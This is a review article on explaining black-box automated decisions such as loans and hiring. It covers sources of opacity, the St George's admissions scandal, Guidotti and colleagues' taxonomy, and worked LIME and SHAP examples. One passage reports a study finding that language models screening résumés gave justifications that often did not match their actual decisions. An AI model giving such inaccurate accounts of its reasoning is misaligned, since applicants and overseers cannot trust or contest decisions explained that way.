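# Explaining Automated Decisions About Individuals: The Debate over Black-Box Models

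## Automated decisions and the black-box problem

An automated decision about an individual is a choice, such as whether to grant a loan or invite someone to an interview, that an organisation bases on the output of a computer model. The model takes data about the person and returns a score, which a rule turns into a yes or a no. Many such models are black boxes: people cannot follow how the model gets from the data to the score, because it is too complex, its owner keeps it secret, or both. A customer can miss out on a phone contract worth 10 euros a month because of a credit score, and an Uber driver can lose their livelihood because of an automated flag, without either learning why. Computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers disagree on how to respond, and some doubt that an explanation is the right remedy.

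### How data become a decision

Decision makers usually want to know something they cannot observe, such as whether a loan applicant will repay or whether a student cheated. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, set out the steps between that unknown and the decision. For a loan, the bank collects features, which are facts about the applicant such as age, salary or the share of available credit in use. A learning algorithm has already used the records of past borrowers, whose outcomes the bank knows, to produce a model, which is a function that takes a new applicant's features and returns an estimated probability of repayment. The bank grants the loan if the estimate is above a set threshold.

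Suppose the threshold is 90% and the model estimates one applicant's chance of repaying at 87%, so the bank refuses the loan. If the estimate is right, 87 of every 100 people with the same features would have repaid, and the bank turns them away to avoid the other 13. Choosing the threshold is therefore an ethical decision, as Freiesleben and colleagues point out, and the bank would still have to make it with a better model.

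Such decisions can go wrong in several ways. Even if the probability is correct, the person may turn out to be one of the 87. The model's estimate can be off because the developers had too little data or chose a poor method. The record can also be wrong, so that the model scores the applicant on an income they do not have.

Developers judge a model mainly by its accuracy, meaning how often its predictions match the true outcomes. They measure accuracy on cases they kept out of the training data, because a model can fit its training data and still fail on new cases.

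### Three sources of opacity

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three reasons why people cannot see how a classification was made: deliberate secrecy, their lack of technical knowledge, and the character and scale of machine-learning algorithms.

A company can keep a model secret whether or not the model is hard to understand. COMPAS, a score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions, is secret because its owner treats it as proprietary. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists several motives for secrecy, including trade secrets, the privacy of other people in the data, and the fear that applicants will game the system.

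Automated decisions can be hard to understand because the reader lacks technical knowledge. Even if a bank published every coefficient of its scoring formula, most loan applicants would understand its decisions no better.

A modern model can contain millions of interdependent variables, and even the engineers who built it cannot trace an output back through them in a way that a person could follow.

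Whether a decision is opaque depends on who is trying to understand it. In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) calls opacity "shallow" when the affected person does not know the reasons but the institution could find them out if it wanted to, and "standard" when the institution's own analysts do not know them either. Someone who receives a refusal letter usually cannot tell which kind they face.

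Explanation methods, which researchers developed to make models understandable, are designed to address complexity. They also help a little with the knowledge gap, since a method can express its result as a plain sentence instead of a table of weights. They cannot overcome secrecy, because most of them work by feeding a model many inputs and recording the outputs, and the owner decides who can do that. An owner can use these methods to issue explanations while keeping the model itself private, which is part of their appeal for companies, but owners will do this only if they are willing or legally required to.

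### The basic vocabulary

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches its output. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) found that researchers recognise a small set of these. A decision tree puts each person through a sequence of tests, such as whether their income is above a certain figure or whether they have missed a payment, until it reaches an outcome. A rule list does the same with if-then statements. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

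Nobody can follow a decision tree with hundreds of branches, even though trees are an interpretable type of model. Researchers mostly count rules, branches or weights and treat smaller models as more interpretable, but size is only a rough proxy for understanding. None of the works that Guidotti and colleagues reviewed included a real experiment on how long people need to understand an explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) doubts that any single definition of interpretability could serve every field, though she notes that people can handle only about seven items at once, which favours short models.

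A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black box's behaviour that a separate method produces after the model is built. Often the method fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box, and the surrogate serves as the explanation. Besides accuracy, a surrogate has fidelity, which is how often its outputs match those of the black box, whether or not the black box is right. If a black box predicts 80 of 100 outcomes correctly and a surrogate gives the same answer as the black box in 90 of the 100 cases, the surrogate's fidelity is 90%, but that figure alone does not determine its accuracy.

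Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers the whole model and every outcome it can produce, while a local explanation covers a single decision. A regulator checking a lender would want a global explanation, but a person whom the lender refused may care only about a local one.

### What people want from an explanation

People want explanations for different purposes, and an explanation that serves one purpose can be useless for another. Wachter and colleagues name three purposes for the person affected: to understand why the decision was made, to find grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change to get a better result in future. Auditors, regulators and the organisation's own staff want explanations so they can check the model for error or bias.

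Müller argues that when someone asks why a bank refused them, a causal account of the computation will not satisfy them, because they are asking for a justification, that is, reasons that would make the refusal acceptable.

Recourse means changing the outcome next time, and contestation means challenging the decision. Both aim at a different result, but Freiesleben and colleagues show that they start from opposite assumptions. Recourse assumes the decision was correct, while contestation assumes it was wrong. An applicant offered recourse would be treated as a bad risk, and the advice, such as paying off the other loan, should make her a better one. A student whom the software falsely flags for cheating wants the accusation withdrawn, so tips on how to write differently in the next exam are no use to her.

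An example from Wachter and colleagues shows that an explanation can serve some purposes but not others. A bank tells an applicant that it refused her loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan at £45,000. If she does earn £30,000, the explanation offers recourse by telling her what income she needs. If she earns £50,000, she learns that the bank's record is wrong and can contest the decision. She doesn't learn in either case whether the bank's model gives lower scores to people from her part of town. Someone would have to examine many decisions together, or the model itself, to find that out.

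### St George's: an unfair program that people could read

Opacity and unfairness are separate problems. Guidotti and colleagues recount a case that shows the difference, the admissions program of St George's Hospital Medical School in London. They describe the program as a tool for screening job applicants, but it screened prospective students.

Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean, wrote the program in the 1970s to save work and make the initial screening of applications more consistent. He studied how he and his fellow assessors chose whom to interview and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its results matched the selection panel's 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 it did all of the initial screening. The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the Commission for Racial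 Equality, then the UK's watchdog on racial discrimination, found that applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and that women lost three on average. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) wrote in *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal, that as many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race.

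The rules were simple. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, uncovered them in a few minutes in November 1986, when he passed an open office door and saw an administrator using the program. Collier (2020), in *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls asking him to enter one candidate as male and Caucasian. The score was 19, which meant an interview. With the same candidate entered as female and non-Caucasian it was 37, which meant rejection. (The difference of 18 is the commission's 15 and three added together.)

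Until then, secrecy and deference had hidden the bias. The same administrator had raised concerns in 1984, and his manager had told him to keep the matter confidential. The Dean had told Collier that he would not understand the program. Lowry and Macpherson reported that many staff did not know what the program contained, and that those who did know failed to report the bias. Accounts differ on how much the school's leadership knew. According to IEEE Spectrum, internal reviewers noticed the rules on names and birthplaces and accepted Franglen's assurance that they hardly mattered. Younge (1995) reports in *Figure it out* that the school maintained nobody had raised the racial element when it reviewed the program.

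A model that people could have read discriminated for years because nobody willing to object had read it. Making a model interpretable does not make it fair. A model too complex to follow might still treat everyone properly, but outsiders would struggle to confirm it.

Still, once someone looked, the written rules gave the commission concrete proof of bias, and the school accepted the findings. The human assessors whose choices Franglen had copied were presumably just as biased, but they had left no rules to inspect. St George's was caught because it had written its prejudices down, even though it had a better record than most London medical schools. Twelve percent of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster.

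### Where such models are in use now

Lending, hiring and the detection of cheating in exams are the standard current examples of automated decisions, and recent evidence is most plentiful for hiring. For *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, took evidence from more than 30 employers and concluded that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making decisions with no meaningful human involvement. In the United States, an applicant alleges that screening software from Workday, a supplier of personnel systems, blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*).

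Some of the newer screeners are large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Recruiters use them for one-off judgements and at scale, according to *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), and it remains unclear how the models weigh factors such as pay against competence. Unlike a credit score, a language model can take in a whole résumé as text instead of a fixed list of features, and it can produce fluent reasons for its decision on request.

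The reasons language models give for their decisions deserve suspicion. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 kinds of job. They found little or no bias linked to candidates' names. But when they asked a model to choose between two candidates, the order of the résumés significantly affected its choice, and the models' decisions often did not match the justifications they gave. Roy and colleagues checked the justifications only against the résumé and the screening rules, so even one that passed might not describe how the model reached its decision.

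### The parties and what divides them

Some researchers want to keep complex models and explain them afterwards. Wachter and colleagues, among them, hold that an organisation can give people what they need to act without opening the black box. Rudin disagrees, arguing that for high-stakes decisions organisations should use interpretable models from the start instead of explaining black boxes. Freiesleben and colleagues think that even well-made explanations of the usual kind give people too little to overturn a decision.

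Philosophers ask whether anyone is owed an explanation, given that human decision makers are often poor at explaining their own decisions. Lawyers disagree about the requirements of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Guidotti and colleagues read it as introducing a right to explanation "to some extent", while Wachter and colleagues deny that it contains a legally binding one. The organisations that run the models also have secrets and profits to protect.

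Much of the debate depends on three questions that evidence can help to answer. How much accuracy, if any, does an organisation lose by using a model that people can read? Do post-hoc explanations accurately describe how their models work? And do explanations, whether from a readable model or a post-hoc method, help people to judge a decision or get a wrong one reversed?

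## Guidotti and colleagues' classification of explanation methods

By 2018 researchers had published dozens of methods for explaining black-box models but disagreed about what an explanation was. Some methods produced a decision tree, others a list of weights or a heat map laid over a photograph. Guidotti and colleagues, six computer scientists in Pisa, sorted the methods by the problem each one solves. They posted their survey as a preprint in February 2018 and published it in ACM Computing Surveys that August.

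Guidotti and colleagues describe an explanation as an interface between people and a decision maker. It must be an accurate stand-in for the decision maker that people can also understand. These demands are in tension, since a short account of a complicated model is easy to read partly because it leaves things out.

### Imitating a black box or replacing it

Guidotti and colleagues first classify explanation methods by what the researcher has to work with. In reverse engineering, a black box already exists, and the researcher tries to reconstruct an explanation from its decisions, usually without access to its training data. In transparent design, the researcher has records of past cases with their true outcomes and builds an interpretable model directly from them.

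In reverse engineering, the researcher usually runs a set of records, such as loan applications, through the black box and uses its decisions as labels to train an interpretable model. The researcher can also make up records, by altering real ones at random or changing one feature at a time, because the black box will return decisions for invented applicants too.

Most of the field was doing this. The survey's four tables hold 77 entries, and only 10 of them are transparent designs.

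### Four problems and their notation

Guidotti and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three problems and treat transparent design as a fourth. They write b for the black box, a function that takes a person's record x and returns a decision y, so that b(x) = y. They use c for an interpretable model, D for a dataset, and f for the process that produces the explanation. The formulas below follow the preprint, which uses simpler notation than the journal version.

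Model explanation is the problem of explaining the whole black box. Its formula is f(b, D) = c_g, where the process f takes the black box b and a set of records D and returns c_g, a global surrogate that imitates b for everyone. The records don't need true outcomes, because the process uses b's outputs instead. For example, Trepan, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1996, imitates a neural network with a decision tree. In the journal version, a further step turns c_g into what the user sees, so a developer might get the full tree and a customer a short list of the most important features.

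An applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her needs a solution to the outcome explanation problem, f(b, D) = c_l, where c_l is a local surrogate that has to match the black box b only for people similar to her. The journal version uses f(b, x) instead, which makes it clearer that the explanation concerns a single record. If c_l is a small decision tree, her explanation is the path her details follow through it. LIME, from 2016, solves this problem by fitting a linear model around the case and reporting its weights.

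Model inspection, f(b, D) = v, returns a visualisation v of some property of the black box, not a surrogate model. Prospector, a tool that Krause and colleagues presented in 2016, changes one feature at a time and plots how the output responds, for instance how predicted risk varies with age. Such a plot can't be used to classify a new applicant, so it has no fidelity to measure, but an auditor might use it to notice that the risk score jumps at age 60 for no good reason.

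In transparent design, a learning procedure L_c produces the interpretable model c directly from the data D, written L_c(D) = c. Here the data must include the true outcomes. Letham, Rudin and colleagues published one such procedure, Bayesian Rule Lists, in 2015 for medical scoring. It learns an ordered list of if-then rules.

The last formula does not include b. A global surrogate is trained to reproduce the black box's outputs, while a transparent model is trained on data about which borrowers repaid. The two can still look the same, for example if both are decision trees with eight branches. A bank that uses the transparent tree makes its decisions by following that tree. If the bank instead uses the black box and publishes the surrogate, the published tree only describes how the decisions are made, and may do so inaccurately.

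### Early methods for extracting trees

Trepan was the first method to approximate a neural network with a single tree. An ordinary tree-learning program soon runs short of training records because it keeps splitting them. If it starts with 1,000 loan records and every test halves the group, about 31 remain on each branch after five tests, which leaves little data for choosing a sixth. Trepan can use as many extra records as it needs because the network can label them. It chooses each test based on how well the test separates the network's answers and on an estimate of the tree's current fidelity.

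Others improved on this method. Boz's DecText (2002) tries four ways of choosing the tests, then prunes the tree from the bottom, replacing a split with a single answer and keeping the smaller tree when its fidelity is higher. In 2009 Johansson and colleagues found that trees grown only on the original training records were the least accurate on new cases, and that adding records labelled by the black box made the trees significantly more accurate.

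That finding makes it harder to separate explaining a black box from replacing it. If the extracted tree predicts well enough, a bank could discard the network and use the tree to make decisions. Guidotti and colleagues make a similar point about REFNE, a method that extracts rules from groups of neural networks. They say it can also serve as a rule-learning method in its own right, which makes it a transparent design.

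Tree ensembles posed a different difficulty because they combine the predictions of many decision trees, each of which a person could read, into a model that nobody can read. Chipman and colleagues observed in 1998 that many trees in such a forest differ in only a few places, so they grouped similar trees and showed one representative of each group. In 2013 Gibbons and colleagues instead used a forest to label a very large artificial dataset, trained one tree on it and cut that tree to a depth of between 6 and 11 nodes, which they considered understandable. One person's path through a tree of that depth is short, but the whole tree can have more than a thousand endpoints, so even a global surrogate may be readable only one case at a time.

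The two forest methods also differ in how much access they need. Chipman and colleagues' method compares the trees inside the forest, so it works only on forests. Gibbons and colleagues used only the forest's outputs, as Trepan uses only a network's. Guidotti and colleagues call such methods generalisable because they would work on any black box.

### Accuracy against fidelity

A surrogate's fidelity is the percentage of test cases in which its output matches the black box's, or c(x) = b(x) in the survey's notation. Fidelity and the black box's accuracy together set limits on the surrogate's accuracy.

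Suppose a black box answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 85 of 100 people, and a surrogate gives the same answer as the black box for 90 of them. The surrogate's accuracy depends on where the 10 mismatches fall. If all 10 are among the 85 people the black box got right, the surrogate is wrong about those 10, and its accuracy is 75%. If all 10 are among the 15 people the black box got wrong, the surrogate is right about those 10, and its accuracy is 95%. Any other split gives an accuracy between these two figures.

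At 95% accuracy, the surrogate would predict better than the model it is supposed to explain, but it would still be a bad explanation for 10 people because it describes a decision they did not get. A refused applicant among them would receive rules under which the bank approves her. The average also does not show who the 10 are. If most of them are self-employed, a self-employed applicant's chance of getting a false explanation is far higher than one in ten.

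Fidelity measures how closely an explanation matches the black box's outputs, even if those outputs are wrong. Guidotti and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 records in which 29% of consumers had credit scores that differed by at least 50 points among three US credit agencies. If each agency's model had a perfect surrogate, such a consumer would get three faithful explanations of three incompatible scores, and none would help her find out which score, if any, was right.

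### The four axes and the tables

The full classification places each method on four axes: the problem it solves, the form of the explanation, the type of black box it can open, and the type of data that the black box takes. Guidotti and colleagues call the form of the explanation the "explanator" and list eight:

- Decision tree: a branching sequence of tests, used mostly for global explanations.
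- Decision rules: if-then statements, which a program can also derive from a tree.
- Feature importance: a weight for each feature, showing how strongly and in which direction it moved the output. Other researchers call this feature attribution.
- Saliency mask: highlighting on the parts of an image or text that did most to cause the outcome.
- Sensitivity analysis: a measure of how far uncertainty in the inputs carries through to the output.
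- Partial dependence plot: a graph of the output against one feature or a few.
- Prototype selection: a typical example that closely resembles the case at hand.
- Activation maximisation: an input that makes a particular neuron in a network respond as strongly as possible.

The form of the rules affects how much a person has to read. In an ordered list, the first rule that fits decides the case, so if rule five decides someone's case, she also has to check that rules one to four did not apply. In an unordered set, each rule can be read on its own, but two rules may fit the same person and give opposite answers, so the designer needs a way to resolve such conflicts.

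The black boxes in the survey are neural networks, deep neural networks (which have more layers), tree ensembles, support vector machines (which separate two classes by the widest possible margin) and other non-linear models. Guidotti and colleagues call a method agnostic if it works on any of these models. The data are tables, images or text.

The rows below come from the survey's tables and include three methods not yet described. LORE, the Pisa group's own method, produces rules for a single case. VisualBackProp, which began as a debugging tool for self-driving cars, highlights the pixels behind an image classifier's output. Prototype Selection classifies by resemblance to a few typical examples.

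| Problem | Method | Year | Explanator | Black box | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | Trepan | 1996 | Decision tree | Neural network | Tables |
| Model explanation | DecText | 2002 | Decision tree | Neural network | Tables |
| Outcome explanation | LIME | 2016 | Feature importance | Any | Any |
| Outcome explanation | LORE | 2018 | Decision rules | Any | Tables |
| Outcome explanation | VisualBackProp | 2016 | Saliency mask | Deep neural network | Images |
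| Inspection | Prospector | 2016 | Partial dependence plot | Any | Tables |
| Inspection | VisualBackProp | 2016 | Saliency mask | Deep neural network | Images |
| Transparent design | Bayesian Rule Lists | 2015 | Decision rules | None | Tables |
| Transparent design | Prototype Selection | 2011 | Prototypes | None | Any |

Fewer local methods were available for tabular data, such as a bank's records on an applicant, than the length of the survey suggests. Half of the 22 entries under outcome explanation work only on images, while all but one of the 25 entries under model explanation work only on tables.

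### What the scheme clarified and what it left out

Before the survey, a company that called its model "explainable" could have meant any of four things. The survey separates these into four problems, so a customer or regulator can ask which one the company has solved. For example, a plot of risk against age doesn't explain why a lender refused a particular applicant. The lender may also be able to explain every refusal without knowing how its model behaves overall.

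The categories overlap more than their formal definitions suggest. VisualBackProp and two other methods each appear in two tables, and Guidotti and colleagues concede that some of the work they list under outcome explanation could equally go under inspection. Highlighted pixels, for example, fit both definitions because they visualise the model and also give the reason for one output.

Guidotti and colleagues also name several things they left out, which matter more than the overlaps to people affected by decisions. They do not distinguish between someone who can query a black box at will and someone who has only a fixed set of its past decisions, because they found too little research on it. Most of the methods they review assume the user can query the model at will, so they are no use to a refused applicant or a charity collecting refusal letters.

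Nearly all the methods also assume that the researcher knows every feature the black box uses. Guidotti and colleagues point out that a company might link what a customer tells it with data from other sources. A surrogate fitted only to the answers on the application form would then attribute the influence of the other data to those answers. If the lender had bought data on applicants' shopping, and shopping habits correlated with postcode, the explanation might name postcode instead.

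Guidotti and colleagues list the user's expertise and available time among the dimensions of interpretability, and observe that someone facing a disaster needs a simpler explanation than someone processing a loan. Neither dimension became an axis of the classification. Only three of the works they cite take the user's expertise into account. They found no experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation for the preprint, and cite two in the journal version. They conclude that nobody had seriously tried to measure how comprehensible an explanation is to people. A bank can use the scheme to identify which kind of explanation a method produces, but not to determine whether its customers will understand it.

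### The 2021 revision

Three of the six authors returned to the subject with new colleagues in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021). They reorganized the classification, sorting methods first by data type and then by the form of explanation the user receives. Inspection no longer has its own branch. They kept three distinctions from the earlier literature: whether a model is interpretable by design or explained afterwards, whether the explanation is global or local, and whether the method works on any black box or only on one type.

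Some methods changed category between 2018 and 2021. Trepan was first classified as generalisable, since it needs only a network's outputs, and later as specific to neural networks, for which Craven and Shavlik designed it. Both descriptions are defensible, but a reader who relied on the later one would wrongly conclude that Trepan could not explain a tree ensemble.

The larger change was that the group tested some of the methods against each other. Bodria and colleagues trained three models on each of two public datasets, one of US adults' incomes and one of German credit applicants, and explained the models' decisions with four local methods. LIME's surrogates matched the black boxes in 96% to almost 100% of cases, and LORE's did about as well where the researchers report a figure. Anchors, which looks for a rule that is enough to fix the decision, ranged from 62% to 99%. SHAP, which gives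 each feature a share of the output, fits no surrogate, so the researchers had to train a classifier on its results to measure its fidelity. Its scores of 61% to 91% are therefore hard to compare with the rest.

These scores call for some caution. The group defined fidelity on test cases in 2018, but in 2021 it described fidelity for local surrogates as agreement with the black box on the records used to train the surrogate, which is easier to achieve.

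They also checked whether the features an explanation ranked highest were the ones that mattered. They removed the features one by one, recorded how the black box's performance changed, and correlated the changes with the importance scores. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect result, and 0 would mean no relation. On the income data, LIME averaged between 0.03 and 0.10, although its fidelity on the same data was at least 96%. SHAP did better, with 0.36 and 0.44 on the two more complex models, but the results for both methods varied widely from person to person. Removing a feature can produce records unlike any real person's, so the test itself may be partly responsible for the low scores. Even so, a surrogate can evidently match nearly all of the black box's outputs while its weights are a poor guide to what drove them.

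None of the four methods was notably stable either, so two similar applicants could receive quite different explanations. LORE had high fidelity but by far the worst stability scores on the credit data. Bodria and colleagues nevertheless judge rules, examples and counterfactuals more suitable for ordinary users than lists of weights, because of their logical form. They may well be right, but their benchmark compared the methods computationally and did not test the explanations on readers.

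### Where counterfactuals and language models fit

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have lent to her if her income had been £45,000. Such an explanation accounts for an outcome, but it fits the 2018 definition of outcome explanation badly because that definition requires an interpretable local predictor, c_l. A program can find a counterfactual without c_l by searching for the record most similar to the applicant's that b approves.

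Guidotti and colleagues ran into this difficulty themselves. They review a 2017 method by Tolomei and colleagues that finds changes that would turn a tree ensemble's refusal into an approval. They write that it "cannot be classified as one of the previous" approaches, but they put it under model explanation and treat its recommendations as the global surrogate c_g, though a list of recommended changes does not predict anything. LORE's counterfactuals fit the scheme better because they come from a local decision tree. They hold for that tree but may not hold for the black box, so an applicant who follows them might still be refused.

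Bodria and colleagues settled where to classify counterfactuals by giving them their own category for both tables and images. They say a good counterfactual should, among other things, be one the person can act on, and they give "You have to double your salary" as an example of useless advice. That standard suits recourse, but it would rule out Collier's test at St George's, which changed only the candidate's recorded sex and race. No applicant could have acted on the result, but it was the best evidence she could have had for contesting the decision.

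Language models are harder to fit into the classification. Later work still uses its basic distinctions. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) sorts LIME, SHAP, Anchors and saliency methods by whether they are local or global and whether they depend on a type of data or model. Those labels apply fairly easily to a language model that only sorts résumés into "interview" and "reject", because it is then a text classifier, and a researcher can delete words and see whether the answer changes. But Bodria and colleagues, who covered text classification and no other text task, called explanations for it "at the very early stages", and every word-highlighting method they tested on reviews did poorly. They noted that removing a single word barely changes what a sentence means.

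A language model used more freely breaks assumptions that the formulas depend on. In b(x) = y, the decision about a person depends only on that person's record, x. When Roy and colleagues asked language models to choose between two candidates, the order of the résumés affected the choice, so x would have to include the rival's résumé and its position on the page. The output y is supposed to be a single label or number, but a language model can return a paragraph, which may include the model's own reasons for its decision. No separate process f has extracted those reasons, and no interpretable model c has produced them. They look like an outcome explanation, but without a surrogate, researchers cannot measure fidelity in the usual way.

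Inspection carries over most easily from the 2018 scheme, since it requires only a representation of some property of the model. The survey already included one example, a 2017 finding by Radford and colleagues that a single neuron in a network trained on text could tell positive from negative sentiment about as well as strong purpose-built systems. Research on the internals of language models would belong in this branch, which the 2021 revision removed.

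## The case for explaining a black box after the fact

Researchers who defend post-hoc explanation usually start with the case of an organisation that already has an accurate model and doesn't want to give it up. They propose that the organisation keep the model, keep it private if it wishes, and use a separate method to explain each decision to the person it affects. Such methods include LIME, SHAP, LORE and counterfactual explanations, which can give a refused applicant rather different accounts of the same decision.

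The argument from accuracy comes mainly from people who build these methods. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, accept that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. But they think large datasets have made complex models more worthwhile, and that explaining a complex model requires a simpler "explanation model" to stand in for it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, add that a method that treats every model as a black box will also work on future models.

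Wachter and colleagues care more about what the affected person can use. They doubt that anyone could explain the logic of a large neural network to a layperson, and a law that required this might rule out many standard techniques. The person can still learn which facts about her the decision depended on. They think she should be told this whether the decision was good or bad for her, and whether or not a human was involved.

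Companies also benefit from this approach. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019), though critical of it, lists several advantages for a company, which can make its model as complex as it likes, need not disclose it, can generate explanations automatically, and appears to satisfy the law in both the United States and Europe. Wachter and colleagues count this appeal to companies as a merit, since companies have less reason to resist a duty they find acceptable.

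Rudin disputes the premise that the complex model is more accurate, and if she is right, the first argument is much weaker. The second argument depends less on that premise, because a company may want to keep even a simple model secret.

### An invented lender

The methods are easiest to compare on a single case. Suppose a lender scores applicants as follows, with money in thousands of euros:

score = 40 + income − debt − 10 × missed payments

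The formula takes off a further 8 points if debt is above 10 and the applicant has missed any payment, and a score of 60 or more qualifies for a loan. Anyone could read this formula, so it is hardly a black box, but its readability lets us check each explanation against the truth. The explanation methods use only its inputs and outputs.

The applicant has an income of 38, a debt of 12 and one missed payment. Her score is 40 + 38 − 12 − 10 − 8 = 48, so the lender refuses her. Some methods also compare her with a reference person, who here has an income of 42, a debt of 6 and no missed payments, and scores 76.

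### LIME: a simple model near one person

Ribeiro and his colleagues introduced LIME, which relies on the idea that a model can be complicated overall and still behave simply for people similar to a given applicant. LIME creates fictional people by altering the applicant's record, gets the black box's score for each of them, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to those who resemble her most. The simple model is usually linear with only a few features, and its weights are the explanation.

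In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f(z) is the black box's score for a made-up person z, g(z) is the simple model's score for the same person, and π(z) is the weight for closeness. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which stops the explanation from growing as complicated as the thing it explains. In their tests on text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues simply capped the number of features.

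The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the applicant and σ is a width the developer chooses. With a width of 2, a made-up person whose debt differs from hers by 1 gets a weight of 0.78, and one whose debt differs by 4 gets 0.02. With a width of 10, the weights are 0.99 and 0.85, so the distant person counts almost as much as the near one.

This choice can greatly change the explanation. With the applicant's income and missed payment held fixed, a line drawn between her scores at debts of 11 and 13 has a slope of −1, which suggests that each thousand of debt lowers her score by one point. She is 12 points short, so she would conclude that she has to pay off everything she owes. A line drawn between debts of 8 and 12 has a slope of −3, which suggests that paying off 4 is enough. The second line happens to give the right answer, although no part of the lender's formula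 subtracts three points per thousand. Its slope is steeper because it spreads the 8-point penalty, which disappears once her debt falls to 10, across the whole interval.

Wachter and colleagues found the same problem in a model with a single variable, where local models varied widely in their estimates of how much the variable mattered. LIME also samples its made-up neighbours at random. Ribeiro and colleagues thought that the weighting made LIME fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if a black box is highly non-linear even close to the person's case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the made-up cases and showing the user the result.

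The best evidence for LIME in "Why Should I Trust You?" comes from a classifier trained to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. It correctly classified 94% of the held-out test messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Someone looking only at the accuracy figure would have trusted a classifier that was likely to fail on messages from anywhere else. This is a success for post-hoc explanation, though it helped the developer rather than a person affected by a decision.

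### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values must add up to a fixed total, unlike LIME's weights, because Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. Here the features are the participants, and the total is the 28-point gap between the reference person and the applicant.

Calculating Shapley values involves changing the reference person into the applicant one feature at a time and noting how the score changes at each step. The order matters because the 8-point penalty applies only once both the high debt and the missed payment are in place, so the whole penalty is added to the effect of whichever comes second. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the score over all possible orders.

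| Feature | Debt changes before missed payment | Missed payment changes before debt | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Debt | −6 | −14 | −10 |
| Missed payment | −18 | −10 | −14 |
| Total | −28 | −28 | −28 |

The general formula for feature i, when there are n features, is

φ(i) = Σ ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

S runs over every set of features other than i, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference person's. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For debt, the four possible sets give (1/3)(−6) + (1/6)(−6) + (1/6)(−14) + (1/3)(−14) = −10.

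Lundberg and Lee brought this into machine learning as SHAP. They pointed out that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain an output as a starting value plus one number per feature. They then set three conditions. The numbers must add up to the model's actual output, a missing feature must get zero, and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, that feature's number must not fall. Only Shapley values meet all three. LIME's usual weights for closeness are rules of thumb that break the first condition, the third or both, so Lundberg and Lee kept LIME's regression and replaced the weights. They call the result Kernel SHAP.

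The result is elegant, but it depends on how one defines a "missing" feature. A credit model can't score somebody whose income is blank, so Lundberg and Lee define the score with some features missing as the average score of people who share the known features. Their starting point is therefore the model's average prediction, whereas the worked example used one reference person. The example is closer to DeepLIFT, one of the six methods they unify, in which the user picks a reference value for each feature.

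These averages are hard to estimate, so developers often assume that the features are independent and fill each gap with values from other people's records. This can give a different explanation. People with a debt of 12 have probably missed more payments than most, so under the original definition, knowing her debt lowers the expected score both because of the debt itself and because it suggests missed payments. Debt's contribution then includes part of the effect of missed payments. Assuming independence avoids this, but the program then scores combinations of debt and payment history that hardly any real person has.

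The choice of comparison can matter even more. If the reference person has the same income and debt as before but has also missed one payment, that person scores 66, which is 18 points more than the applicant. Income still accounts for −4 points, but debt now accounts for −14 and the missed payment for nothing. The biggest reason for her refusal has dropped out of the explanation, even though the model, the applicant and her score are unchanged. A lender's explanation using SHAP values is therefore incomplete unless it also reports whom the lender compared her with.

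Exact calculation is also slow. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so 20 features give more than a million. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes the shortcuts developers use, including Kernel SHAP for any model and Tree SHAP for models made of decision trees.

### LORE: rules with a way out

LIME and SHAP both return numbers. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) wanted explanations closer to ordinary reasoning. Their method, LORE, explains a decision with simple if-then rules, which they assumed people can follow. It needs only the model's decisions, such as approve or refuse, not its scores.

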